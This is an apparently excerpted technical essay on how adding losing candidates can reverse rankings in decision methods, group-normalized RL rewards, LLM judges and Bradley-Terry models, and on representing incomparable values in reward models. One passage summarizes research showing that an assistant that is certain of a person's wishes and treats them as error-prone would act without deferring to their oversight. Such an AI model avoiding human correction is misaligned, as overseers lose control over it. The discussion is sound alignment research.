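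Saaty takes one example from earlier work on choice theory. A woman in a small town prefers the first of two hats until the shop assistant finds a second copy of it. She then picks the other, because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. With these weights, the first hat initially wins by 0.6 to 0.4, but loses by 0.238 to 0.514 after the copy appears.

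But the order reverses here because Saaty also changes the judgments of rareness, not because of the rescaling. The two hats start out equally rare, and afterward the second is six times as rare as the first. With those new judgments, the second hat would win even if the calculation left out the copy. An ordinary weighted sum with the updated rareness scores would give the same result.

The same is true of Saaty's example about a company that needs computer skills. Susan is better than Jack at everything else, but Jack has those skills and ranks higher. The company then hires John, who also has computer skills but is not as good as Jack, and Susan now ranks above Jack. The company's need has changed because John already meets part of it, though Saaty presents this as a reversal with no change in the criteria or their weights.

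A second copy of Response A gives no such reason to change the ranking. The reply is no less accurate or kind than before, and the patient will still receive only one. The earlier examples show that a new option can justify a new ranking, but they don't justify a reversal that comes only from rescaling the scores.

In Saaty's marketing example, shoppers who find a $300 product too expensive next to a $150 one often come to prefer it when the seller adds a similar product for $1,000. This is good evidence about how people shop, but a poor reason to build the same weakness into a reward model, because the seller added the third product to influence the choice.

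### Testing methods for reversal

Outranking methods can also reverse rankings, even though they don't add up scores. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) proposed three tests for any multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) method in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*. Replacing a losing option with a worse one should not change the winner. If the method ranks the options two at a time, the results should not form a cycle, and combining them should give the same ranking as running the method on all the options together.

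ELECTRE II and ELECTRE III failed all three tests. One failure involved a real decision about where in Ireland to build a wastewater plant, with five sites and seven criteria. ELECTRE II put one site alone in first place. When Wang and Triantaphyllou lowered every score of a losing site by 1 point, the winner tied for first with another site whose scores they hadn't changed.

A losing option can change the winner mainly because of the step that turns pairwise results into a ranking. Suppose two options are equally good when compared directly, but the first beats a third option strongly and the second beats it weakly. The first then ranks higher. If the third option gets bad enough that both beat it strongly, the first two tie. Some thresholds can also shift, because the method computes them from all the options present.

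Wang and Triantaphyllou see this as a reason to distrust the rankings. Figueira and Roy (2009), in *A note on the paper, "Ranking irregularities when evaluating alternatives"*, replied that ELECTRE's results should be interpreted differently. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025) explain in *Closing a 17-Year Gap* that this reply rests on the view that decision analysis doesn't uncover a true ranking that already exists. On this view, instability can be a sign that the data don't settle the order.

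That defense is reasonable when an analyst can stop and discuss an unstable result with the decision-maker. It helps much less in a training run, where an algorithm immediately uses whatever ranking it gets.

To check how common the problem is, Cabral and colleagues also reproduced 27 worked examples from 20 published MCDA methods, following each original calculation as closely as they could. The original papers used these examples to demonstrate their methods, so nobody had chosen them to make the methods fail.

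| Test | Examples that passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| The winner survives when a losing option gets worse | 26 |
| Two-option comparisons form no cycle | 23 |
| Two-option comparisons reproduce the full ranking | 14 |

In the last test, any change of position counts as a failure. Nine examples failed it even though their two-option comparisons had no cycles. Cabral and colleagues explain that many methods compute scaling constants or reference points from all the options, so they score two options differently when the others are absent.

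The high pass rate on the first test also calls for some caution, because Cabral and colleagues usually worsened an option by no more than its gap to the next one in the ranking. A method could pass this test and still change its winner when a very poor option is added.

### Normalizing each criterion within a group

The same thing can happen when developers divide each criterion's scores by their standard deviation within a group before adding them, as GDPO does. The following calculation illustrates this with invented scores.

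With equal weights, A and B tie when they are the only responses in the group. The table adds a third response, C, in two versions, each worse than A and B on both criteria. Accuracy is listed first.

| Third response | Spread of accuracy | Spread of kindness | Accuracy points that offset one kindness point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Tie |
| C scores 5 and 1 | 1.70 | 2.05 | 0.83 | A ahead by 0.79 |
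| C scores 0 and 3 | 3.74 | 1.25 | 3.00 | B ahead by 0.80 |

The first version of C is very unkind, which widens the spread of kindness scores and makes each point of kindness count for less. The second is very inaccurate, which has the same effect on accuracy. In both cases A and B keep their original scores and the stated weights stay equal, but the exchange rate between kindness and accuracy changes by a factor of more than three.

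The standard deviations behind these figures use the number of responses as the divisor. Dividing by one less than that number, as in the earlier GDPO example, gives the same winners but shrinks each one's lead to 0.65.

GDPO would therefore favor A in one group and B in the other. Its final normalization across the batch can't undo this, because it shifts and rescales all the totals together. GRPO avoids this problem when it starts from a fixed weighted sum, because it normalizes only the totals.

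One unusual group won't do much harm in a long training run, but the average effect can still matter because the exchange rate depends on how much the model's responses vary. If the model becomes consistently kind while its accuracy still varies a lot, the spread of kindness scores shrinks, and a one-point difference in kindness counts for more. Developers can avoid this by measuring the spreads once, on a fixed set of responses, and using those numbers throughout. They would still be choosing an exchange rate, but it would not depend on which candidates were in the group.

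### Judges that see all the candidates

A language-model judge has no explicit normalization step, but adding a losing candidate can still change its choice. Chang and colleagues tested this with judges that compare images generated from a text prompt. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B picked image A from three good candidates. The researchers then added an image made for a different prompt, which the judge had rated 1.1 out of 10 when shown it alone. The judge switched to image B with near certainty.

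The full test used 300 prompts and five open-weight judges. For each prompt, the judge was given the three images that people had ranked highest, plus a fourth. The same judge had to rate the fourth image at least one point below the two best and choose those two over it in direct comparisons, whichever image came first.

A judge might change its answer just because the input is different. To test for this, Chang and colleagues tried adding up to fifty different worse images for each prompt, then fifty near-identical copies of one worse image. They counted how often the winner depended on which image they added.

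| Judge | Winner depends on which worse image (%) | Winner depends on which near-copy (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1 | 9.0 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6 | 10.1 | 23.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.3 | 18.1 | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward 7B | 46.4 | 17.6 | 28.9 |

The added image itself almost never won. In Qwen3-VL-32B's case, this happened in 0.1% of trials.

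These percentages measure how easily someone could find an image that changes the winner, not how often a random bad image does, so they don't mean that one would do so 40% of the time. A single worse image changed the winner about as often as a single near-copy or a plain grey square did. Worse images had a larger effect only over many attempts, because different worse images can lead to different winners. This is a more serious concern if an optimizer or an attacker is looking for such an image.

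The effect also appeared among eight images generated for the same prompt, as in a GRPO group. Replacing one losing image with another losing image changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice among the other seven in more groups than replacing it with a near-copy did, a difference of 17.6 percentage points. Averaging the model's answers over different orders still left a difference of 11.8 points.

Chang and colleagues' remedy, Swap-Pair, shows the judge only two images at a time. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method adds the two log-odds, which cancels any constant preference for the first image. Pairwise results can still form cycles, so the method then removes any image X if another image beats both X and everything X beats. It ranks the remaining images by how many comparisons they win. Chang and colleagues prove that adding an image that this step would remove can't change the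 winner, as long as the other pairwise results stay the same.

With Swap-Pair, the excess fell to between 0 and 1.4 points on the five judges. The researchers also compared ways of using Qwen3-VL-8B to choose among eight images and to train an image generator. They measured quality with HPSv2.1, a separate model of human preferences.

| | Rating each image alone | Showing all images together | Swap-Pair |
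|---|---|---|---|
| Choice changes when the images are reordered (% of groups) | 0.0 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Excess changes when a losing image is exchanged (points) | 0.0 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Share of the possible quality gain from choosing well (%) | 43.1 | 47.5 | 64.2 |
| Trained generator beats the original (% of prompts) | 56.2 | 55.0 | 66.4 |

People also preferred images from the generator trained with Swap-Pair to those from the one trained with all images shown together, in 58.6% of judgments. Swap-Pair requires 56 calls to the judge instead of one for each group of eight images, which nearly doubled the time for each training step.

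The protection is weaker in training than in selection. When used as a reward, Swap-Pair counts each image's wins and skips the step that removes beaten images. An image that loses every comparison can't change the order of the others. But an image that beats A and loses to B gives B an extra win that A doesn't get, which can change their order.

All the judges received the same general decision prompt, so these results don't show how stating a criterion affects whether a losing candidate changes the winner. A list model such as RewardAnything also reads its candidates together, so developers could test it in the same way. Running the test separately for each criterion would show whether the losing candidate affects the individual scores or only how the model combines them.

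### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, as do all models that satisfy Luce's choice axiom. In a well-known counterexample, half of all travelers choose a car and half choose a red bus. If a blue bus is added and the odds of car against red bus stay even, each option should get a third of the travelers. But we would expect the two buses to split the bus travelers, leaving the car with half.

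Splitting votes between identical options can change the winner. If 55% of travelers prefer a bus to a car, a single bus beats the car 55 to 45. With a second, identical bus, and nobody changing their mind, each bus gets about 27.5% and the car wins with 45%.

The same similarity has a different effect in pairwise comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena. If one score per chatbot is enough, two chatbots' results against shared opponents should predict how often each beats the other.

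The votes between related chatbots were more one-sided than this. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that had a winner, while their results against the same opponents implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues measured the difference with a multiplier k:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j),

where k is 1 for unrelated chatbots. They estimated k at 1.37 for versions of one chatbot, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% chance of winning into about 76%.

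One explanation is that related chatbots share most of their strengths and quirks, which cancel out when people compare them, so people judge the remaining differences with less noise. If the noise in judging two related chatbots has correlation ρ, and the noise for unrelated chatbots is uncorrelated, then k = 1/√(1 − ρ). The estimated k of 1.37 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47.

This would add to the problem of units for a reward model. If judgments are less noisy when responses are similar, the same difference in quality produces a larger gap in log-odds for a similar pair than for a dissimilar one. A single score per response can't reproduce both gaps, even if it ranks all the responses correctly.

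Bakshi and colleagues don't claim that this carries over to reward models, which score individual answers to a prompt. It plausibly could, because two answers from the same model are similar. Evidence from human judgments of summaries is mixed. Pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 overall, but the effect didn't hold up in the training split alone.

Correcting for related chatbots hardly changed the Arena leaderboard, so these human votes are evidence of inaccurate odds but not of a different ranking. They also can't show what happens when a third answer is added, because users never see three at once.

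Bakshi and colleagues studied that question with language-model judges. Eight chatbots answered 200 prompts, and four judges chose from sets of two or three answers. In one comparison, a judge chose among an answer from one chatbot, an answer from an unrelated chatbot, and a third answer. The third came from either a chatbot related to the first or an unrelated one of similar strength.

When the third answer came from a relative, the odds of judges choosing the outsider over the first answer were about 11% higher on average across the pooled prompts. This is a small red-bus effect. Within individual prompts, the increase fell to about 3%, and the uncertainty range included zero. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear effect.

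Pooling votes across prompts can create this effect even if the odds on each prompt stay fixed. Related chatbots tend to do well on the same prompts, so one takes votes from the other mainly where both are strong, which can shift the pooled odds.

### Hidden criteria and the Borda count

Mixing different criteria can cause a similar problem during training. When annotators don't say which criterion they used, an ordinary reward model in effect takes a Borda count, ranking responses by how often they beat the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) proved this, as Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) explain in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*.

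Suppose 40% of annotators judge only accuracy and 60% judge only kindness, without making mistakes. A beats B 40% of the time, so the reward model ranks B first. Now add Response D, which scores 7 on accuracy and 3 on kindness. Every annotator prefers A to D. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the win rates are as follows.

| | Against A | Against B | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
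| Response A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Response B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Response D | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

A now has the best average, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives A about a 58% chance of beating B. Yet 60% of annotators still choose B over A. D helps A because A always beats D, while B loses to D among the annotators who care about accuracy.

The annotators who prefer A would do so by the same margin if nobody had written D. This weakens one possible defense of the result, which is that D's accuracy lies between A's and B's and so might suggest that the margin is wide. The Borda count also depends on how many such responses the dataset contains, which a developer may never have considered.

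Maura-Rivero and colleagues showed the same reversal in a training simulation. Their prompt asked for a favorite color, and they invented a population in which two fifths rank red first, green second and blue third, while three fifths rank blue first, red second and green third. They then trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 2,048 comparisons generated from these preferences.

The model trained with RLHF almost always answered blue when red and blue were the only options, but almost always answered red when the data included green. Nobody in the population prefers green to red, and everyone's preference between red and blue is the same in both cases.

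The researchers compared this with a method that aims for a maximal lottery, the same idea as the von Neumann winner in Bhatia and colleagues' work. A model trained this way answered blue nearly every time, with or without green. In another simulation, where the majority preferences formed a cycle, the method produced each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green.

The simulation uses one prompt, three possible answers and invented voters, so it shows how the reversal happens but not how common it is in real data.

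Stating the criterion removes the hidden mixture. Whether or not D is in the set, an annotator asked about accuracy chooses A over B, and one asked about kindness chooses B over A. A developer then has to decide how much each criterion counts. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on the original scores, A and B tie with or without D, and the tie at least follows directly from the declared weights.

### Stability and tradeoffs

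A reward model can always satisfy condition alpha and still represent tradeoffs badly, as it would if it scored responses only by their length. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, rating each image alone produced no reversals but captured the smallest share of the possible quality gain of all the methods they compared.

Scoring responses separately also protects only the finished model. In the Borda example, D had already changed the order of A and B by the time training ended. Every later choice between them would be consistent, so a test that adds candidates to the finished model would miss the problem. To detect it, developers would have to retrain the model on different comparisons.

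A reversal also does not show that a model respects several values. In the normalization example, the weights were equal throughout, and the winner changed because of a poor response that nobody would send. The patient, the question and both replies stayed the same, so nothing relevant to the tradeoff between accuracy and kindness changed. A judge that switches from A to B after seeing such a response is therefore not weighing those values according to context, though it may look that way.

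A new candidate can still justify a different ranking, for example by giving the judge relevant information. Suppose a third reply is badly written and cruel but mentions a treatment that B includes and A leaves out. A judge who had missed the omission now has a good reason to prefer B. Chang and colleagues similarly allow that a strong new candidate might lead a judge to reconsider how to weigh the two existing ones, which is one reason they used only images the judge considered worse.

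The reasoning in the hat example also applies when users see several responses or the developer wants a varied group. A near-copy then adds little, however good it is, and makes the original less valuable too.

Even then, the training method may not do what the developer intended. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that depend on the other responses in a group, such as a bonus for variety. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a response loses some of its advantage when it raises the rewards of the others. With two responses per prompt, the version of GRPO analyzed in the paper gives no credit for a symmetric variety bonus, so two different good answers get zero advantage, just as two copies of one would.

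Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions where the model was supposed to reproduce the spread of human opinion. With two responses per question, GRPO raised the error from 0.20 to 0.49 because the model converged on the majority answer. Crediting each response for its effect on the whole group lowered the error to 0.08.

Best-of-N selection is usually simpler because the patient sees only one reply. A losing candidate can matter only through the information it gives the judge. Developers can test for this by removing the candidate and giving the judge that information directly. In the treatment example, they would tell the judge that A omits a treatment option. If the judge then prefers B, the omission can explain the switch, but if it still prefers A, something else about the third reply caused it.

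## Values with no common measure

When a judge doesn't know that a reply omits a treatment, pointing this out can settle the comparison. But a doctor might know everything relevant about Response A and Response B and still find them incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either.

Incomparability is a relation between options, such as two responses. Incommensurability is a relation between values, such as accuracy and kindness, that have no common unit of measurement. Many philosophers use "incommensurable" for both, which makes it easy to infer one from the other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the options are comparable even though the values are incommensurable. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake serve very different values, and each option is better in its own respect, yet nobody finds the choice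 hard.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, summarizes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's case for incommensurable values as the claim that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, however much people learn about them. Spizzirri concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. That conclusion needs the further premise that incommensurable values leave some pairs of responses unranked, because any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many responses can be represented on a single numerical scale, even if the values behind it share no unit.

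### The small-improvement argument

Suppose any weight on accuracy from 0.2 to 0.6 is defensible, with the rest on kindness, and there is no reason to prefer one weight in this range over another.

| | Accuracy | Kindness | Total at weight 0.2 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 9 | 4 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Kinder version of A | 9 | 5 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Response B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

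Neither A nor B is better, because B wins at a weight of 0.2 and A wins at 0.6. They are not equally good either. If they were, any improvement to A would make it better than B. The kinder version of A is better than A at every weight in the range, yet it still loses to B at 0.2.

The range allows exchange rates from about 0.7 to 4 points of accuracy per point of kindness. Compared with B, Response A gains 1.5 points of accuracy for each point of kindness it loses, and the kinder version gains 3. Both rates fall within the range, so whether either response beats B still depends on the weight. If the kindness score rises above 5.25, the response beats B at every allowed weight.

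Philosophers usually make the argument without numbers. *Parity of Value* (2007) gives a version in which Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo in creative genius. A slightly improved Mozart would be better than the real one, but still not better than Michelangelo.

### Ignorance, vagueness or a real gap

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, describes three common reactions to such cases and adds a fourth.

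Some philosophers think that one option must be better, or the two must be equal, even if nobody can find out which. On this view, one weight is correct. If it is 0.45, A scores 6.25 and is better than B. The small-improvement argument then fails because the kinder version is also better than B, even though the doctor doesn't know it.

Wang rejects the ignorance view with the example of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, the choice would still seem hard, so knowing the outcomes may not be enough to settle it. This doesn't refute the ignorance view, because the student could still be ignorant of the correct weight to give each outcome.

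Joseph Raz developed the standard account of incomparability, on which A and B are incomparable when it is false that A is better than B, false that A is worse, and false that they are equally good (Constantinescu, 2011, *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*). John Broome instead explains these cases by vagueness. Like "tall", "better than" may have no sharp boundary, so that "A is better than B" is neither true nor false in these cases.

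Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incomparability of Raz's kind. His argument relies on a "collapsing principle". Roughly, if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) raises doubts about this argument and describes a model that allows both vagueness and incomparability. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without the principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases.

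Chang proposes that A and B may be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable. She argues for this partly through a chain of small steps. A response with 9 on accuracy and 1 on kindness loses to B at every weight from 0.2 to 0.6, so the two are clearly comparable. Raising its kindness by a tenth of a point at a time eventually makes it match A. If no step that small can make two comparable responses incomparable, A must be comparable with B. Since A is not better, worse or equally good, some other relation must hold.

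Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chain depends on the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. In the example with weights, one small step does make the difference, because the response starts to beat B at a weight of 0.6 when kindness passes 1.5.

For a developer, the most important disagreement is between the ignorance view and the others. If one weight is correct, better evidence should narrow the range, and averaging over the remaining weights is reasonable in the meantime. If no single weight is correct, the range could remain even with complete evidence. The dispute between Raz and Chang affects whether a choice between A and B can be justified, since Chang thinks justification requires the two to be comparable, but it doesn't change which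 pairs a reward model should decline to rank.

### Several utilities instead of one

Economists can represent preferences with gaps by using a set of utility functions U:

x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

If every function gives x and y the same value, they are equally good. If some functions favor x and others favor y, the two are incomparable. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to Robert Aumann, who developed utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. Efe Ok later represented incomplete preferences with several utility functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok then extended the idea to gambles, keeping the other axioms of expected utility theory.

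Giving incomparable responses the same score does not represent their incomparability. If response A and a kinder version of A are both incomparable with response B, both would have to tie with B. They would then tie with each other, although the kinder version is clearly better. A single score per response therefore cannot both rank every better response higher and reserve ties for incomparable pairs.

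A criterion-conditioned reward model already provides a set of utilities, because r(x, y | accuracy) and r(x, y | kindness) can serve as two members of U. One response is then better only if it dominates the other, and this comparison requires no exchange rate between accuracy and kindness.

But this rule leaves too much undecided. A response that scores 9 on accuracy and 5.9 on kindness would be incomparable with B, which scores 6 on both, because of a tenth of a point. More criteria make this worse. If each criterion favored either response with equal probability, independently of the others, one response would win on every criterion half the time with two criteria, but only about 0.2% of the time with ten. Real criteria often agree with one another, so the true figure should be higher, but a long rubric would still leave many pairs unranked.

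A developer can take a position between this rule and a single scale by allowing a range of weights. U then contains the weighted sum for every weight in the range, instead of the two criteria themselves. Allowing all weights from 0 to 1 gives dominance again, apart from some ties at the extremes, and allowing only 0.4 gives an ordinary weighted sum. With a range from 0.2 to 0.6, the response with 9 and 5.9 beats B by at least half a point. Each total changes linearly with the weight, so the developer only has to check the two ends of the range.

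Wang proposes much the same idea, using an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. The system ranks one option above another only if all the models agree, and treats the choice as hard if they disagree. Wang borrows the idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members each hold a permissible ranking. Robust optimization also uses a range of weights, but it assumes one of them is correct. Wang presents the ensemble as a concept and doesn't test it.

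*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests several formats for preferences with gaps, including giving each option an interval of utilities. Intervals can lose information that a set of weights keeps. A's total runs from 5.0 to 7.0, and the kinder version's from 5.8 to 7.4. Because the intervals overlap, a rule that requires one to lie wholly above the other doesn't rank the kinder version as better, but comparing the totals weight by weight shows that it is. Ruth Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* rejects intervals for another reason, and gives a proof that they are incompatible with parity.

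Using a range of weights from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't avoid the problem of units, because those numbers have meaning only for particular scales. The exact endpoints are also hard to justify, since if 0.2 is defensible, 0.19 probably is too. As with outranking thresholds, a developer should check whether small changes to the range alter the verdict.

### What forced choices hide

Human preference data usually contains no sign of incomparability because annotators have to pick a winner. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyze what happens when a person has two utilities in mind and must choose anyway. They assume the person combines the two with a weight that varies from one choice to the next.

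Suppose a doctor's weight on accuracy is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A beats B whenever the weight is above 0.4, and the kinder version of A beats B whenever it is above 0.25. The doctor would then choose A over B about 50% of the time, and the kinder version over B about 93% of the time.

| Comparison | How often the doctor picks the response named first |
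|---|---|
| A against B | 50% |
| Kinder version of A against B | About 93% |
| Kinder version of A against A | Practically always |

A Bradley-Terry model would give A and B the same score because they split evenly, so it would predict that the kinder version beats each of them equally often. It can't fit both of the other rows exactly, and it treats the doctor's reversals as noise. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a rational person who chooses this way appears error-prone under a model that assumes a single utility. The apparent noise is greater when the two utilities conflict.

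The doctor is perfectly consistent when one response is kinder and no less accurate, but less consistent when one is kinder and the other is more accurate. Repeated choices on the same pairs could reveal this conflict, but most datasets record only one choice per pair.

Benavoli and colleagues focus mainly on human oversight. In their model, an AI assistant proposes an action and can carry it out or defer to a person, who may switch the assistant off. If the assistant is certain what the person wants but believes the person makes mistakes, deferring is never its best move. Forcing a rational person to choose between options they can't compare can make them appear to make such mistakes, and the assistant would then act without deferring. If people can answer that two options are incomparable, no other action is clearly better than deferring to a rational person.

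Even an assistant that allows for incomparability does worse by deferring to a person who makes mistakes if it is certain what that person wants. Since real people make mistakes, assistants also need to be uncertain about what people want.

Wang's "unreliability problem" is another consequence of forced choices. If someone chooses Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, the record is the same whether they preferred Lisbon, picked arbitrarily between incomparable cities, or found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over.

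Wang adds a "blockage problem". A group of ethicists could agree with certainty that no single set of weights is correct, but a system with one set of weights couldn't represent their view. This is a stronger point than Wang's third, that people may distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. As Wang acknowledges, people have long relied on ordinary software that never finds a choice hard.

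### Learning from a fourth answer

In July 2026, Drago and colleagues proposed training on comparisons with four possible answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. Their model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities, so that an answer with a higher score is more likely. With two objectives, let d₁ and d₂ be the first option's leads on each. The scores are:

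- first is better: (d₁ + d₂)/2
- second is better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β

α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly conflict between the objectives pushes the person toward "incomparable". The probability of each answer is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the values in the researchers' simulation, the formula gives the following results.

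| Leads on the two objectives | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 3 and −2 (A against B) | 15% | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| 8 and −1 | 55% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 40% |

The last row shows that a large enough gain on one objective can outweigh a small loss on the other, so the model does more than check for dominance. When the differences are large, "better" becomes the most likely answer once the gain is about 5.8 times the loss, which corresponds to admissible weights from about 0.15 to 0.85.

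The model still contains a single scale, though. The log-odds of "first is better" against "second is better" equal d₁ + d₂, as in a Bradley-Terry model of the total. The model therefore assumes one fixed exchange rate whenever the person states a preference, although the person can decline to use that rate by choosing the new answer.

Drago and colleagues prove that adding the answer "incomparable" makes learning harder. Any model with the behavior they want has a non-convex loss, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. Their bound on the resulting error includes a part that more data doesn't reduce, and it grows with the share of "incomparable" answers. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best solution.

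The answers also don't fully determine the objectives. They determine the total utility of each option, up to a constant. With two objectives, they don't determine which is which or how strongly the two conflict, because a larger conflict with a smaller γ predicts the same answers. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well.

A criterion-conditioned reward model could supply the missing information by scoring accuracy and kindness separately, which would leave only the units of those scores and γ unknown. In this model, people's stated preferences would determine the units, and their "incomparable" answers would determine γ. Developers could then estimate a central exchange rate between accuracy and kindness, and how far a trade must be from that rate before people will call one response better.

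So far, the only experiment uses a simulated expert in a five-by-five grid. In one version, an agent has two goals: reaching a target in the bottom corner and staying in the top row. After 5,000 comparisons, the method recovered the reward for the target almost exactly and the general pattern of the reward for the top row. When a third goal, avoiding obstacles, was added, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two rewards, as the theory predicts. The simulated expert generated its answers from the same formula that the method fits, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test whether people's answers follow that formula or whether the method works for language models.

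Benavoli and colleagues use a different kind of feedback, in which a person can keep more than one option. If one option is better on both of the person's utilities, they keep only that one, and if the utilities conflict, they keep both options. In a simulation with two hidden utilities, 100 such choices among 60 options were enough to recover the shape of both utilities. But the method recovers only the order of the options on each utility, so it can't provide an exchange rate between the utilities or a range of weights.

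### Can people recognize incomparability?

An annotator who selects "incomparable" may really be unsure, indifferent or tired. Wang doubts that most people can reliably distinguish these states from incomparability, because doing so takes careful conceptual work. If a few trained experts did the labeling instead, they wouldn't represent everyone else.

Drago and colleagues cite psychological studies that give some reason for optimism. People put off decisions more often when the options conflict, although they also do so when the options are similarly attractive. In a 2022 study, people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than standard rational choice did. This suggests that letting people decline to choose improves the data, even if they can't explain why they declined.

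Researchers can also test for indifference without asking for the label. They can ask an annotator to compare A with B, then repeat the question with a slightly kinder A. If the annotator considered the original two equally good, they should now prefer the kinder A. If they still have no preference, indifference is a poor explanation, provided that they noticed the improvement and prefer the kinder version to the original A.

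Uncertainty is harder to rule out, since a doctor who doesn't know what the patient wants may respond in the same way. Researchers could test for it by supplying the missing fact. If the doctor learns that the patient asked for exact figures and immediately chooses A, the problem was uncertainty. If the doctor has all the facts and still can't choose, the cause is either incomparability or ignorance of the correct weight, and no test of choices is likely to distinguish the two.

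### Choosing without a ranking

Another objection is that a system must eventually act. Spizzirri argues that keeping every undominated option only postpones the problem, because choosing among them requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision each time. This is true of the final action, but choosing A over B doesn't imply that A is better. The difference matters in training because a reward that ranks A above B makes B less likely in the future, while one that treats them as incomparable need not.

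A more technical worry is that incomplete preferences may permit a series of choices that ends with a worse option than it began with. Suppose an assistant is revising a reply and starts with a kinder version of reply A. It may replace this with reply B, since neither is better, and then replace B with the original A, since neither of those is better either. Both changes are permissible, but the original A is worse than the kinder version.

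This can't happen if the assistant considers all three replies together, because the kinder version rules out the original A. If the replies come in sequence, the assistant can remember what it has given up and refuse anything worse, so it would reject A after moving to B. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* similarly argues that rationality doesn't require globally coherent preferences, and that agents without them can avoid exploitation.

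But this solution needs memory, which a reward model lacks if it scores each reply afresh. A simpler solution is to pick one admissible weight at the start of the task and keep it throughout. The kinder version beats A at every weight in the range, so the assistant can never move from the kinder version to A through a series of trades. It would act on a single scale for the whole task, but this doesn't imply that the scale is the only correct one.

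### What a reward model could return

When a system selects among finished responses, the reward model could return a set of them. For the prognosis question, the system could then show the doctor both A and B. Wang describes a similar approach to allocating donated livers in the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules and measured outcomes such as total deaths and differences in access between regions. They set aside the rules that others dominated and left policymakers to choose among the rest. This partly answers Spizzirri's objection that human decisions don't scale, because people had to choose a rule only once, and it could then allocate every organ automatically.

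Benavoli and colleagues distinguish two definitions of the set. The wider one keeps every response that no other response beats on all the utilities, and the narrower one keeps only responses that are best on at least one. The compromise response M, which scores 7 on accuracy and 5 on kindness, stays only under the wider definition. With weights from 0.2 to 0.6, neither A nor B beats M at every weight, but no weight makes M the best of the three. A developer who wants to offer compromises should use the wider definition.

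In training, the reward model could abstain. Discarding incomparable pairs is already common, according to Drago and colleagues, but this loses the information that the values conflict there. A developer could instead compute each response's advantage at both ends of the range and update the language model only when both advantages have the same sign. In a group of three responses (A, the kinder version and B), the differences from the group mean are as follows.

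| | At weight 0.2 | At weight 0.6 | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | −0.6 | 0.2 | None |
| Kinder version of A | 0.2 | 0.6 | Reinforce |
| Response B | 0.4 | −0.8 | None |

If the group contained only A and B, neither would get an update. This keeps training from favoring one side of a hard choice, but a wide range of weights would leave little to learn from. The signs depend on the group average, so adding a poor third response could change which responses get reinforced.

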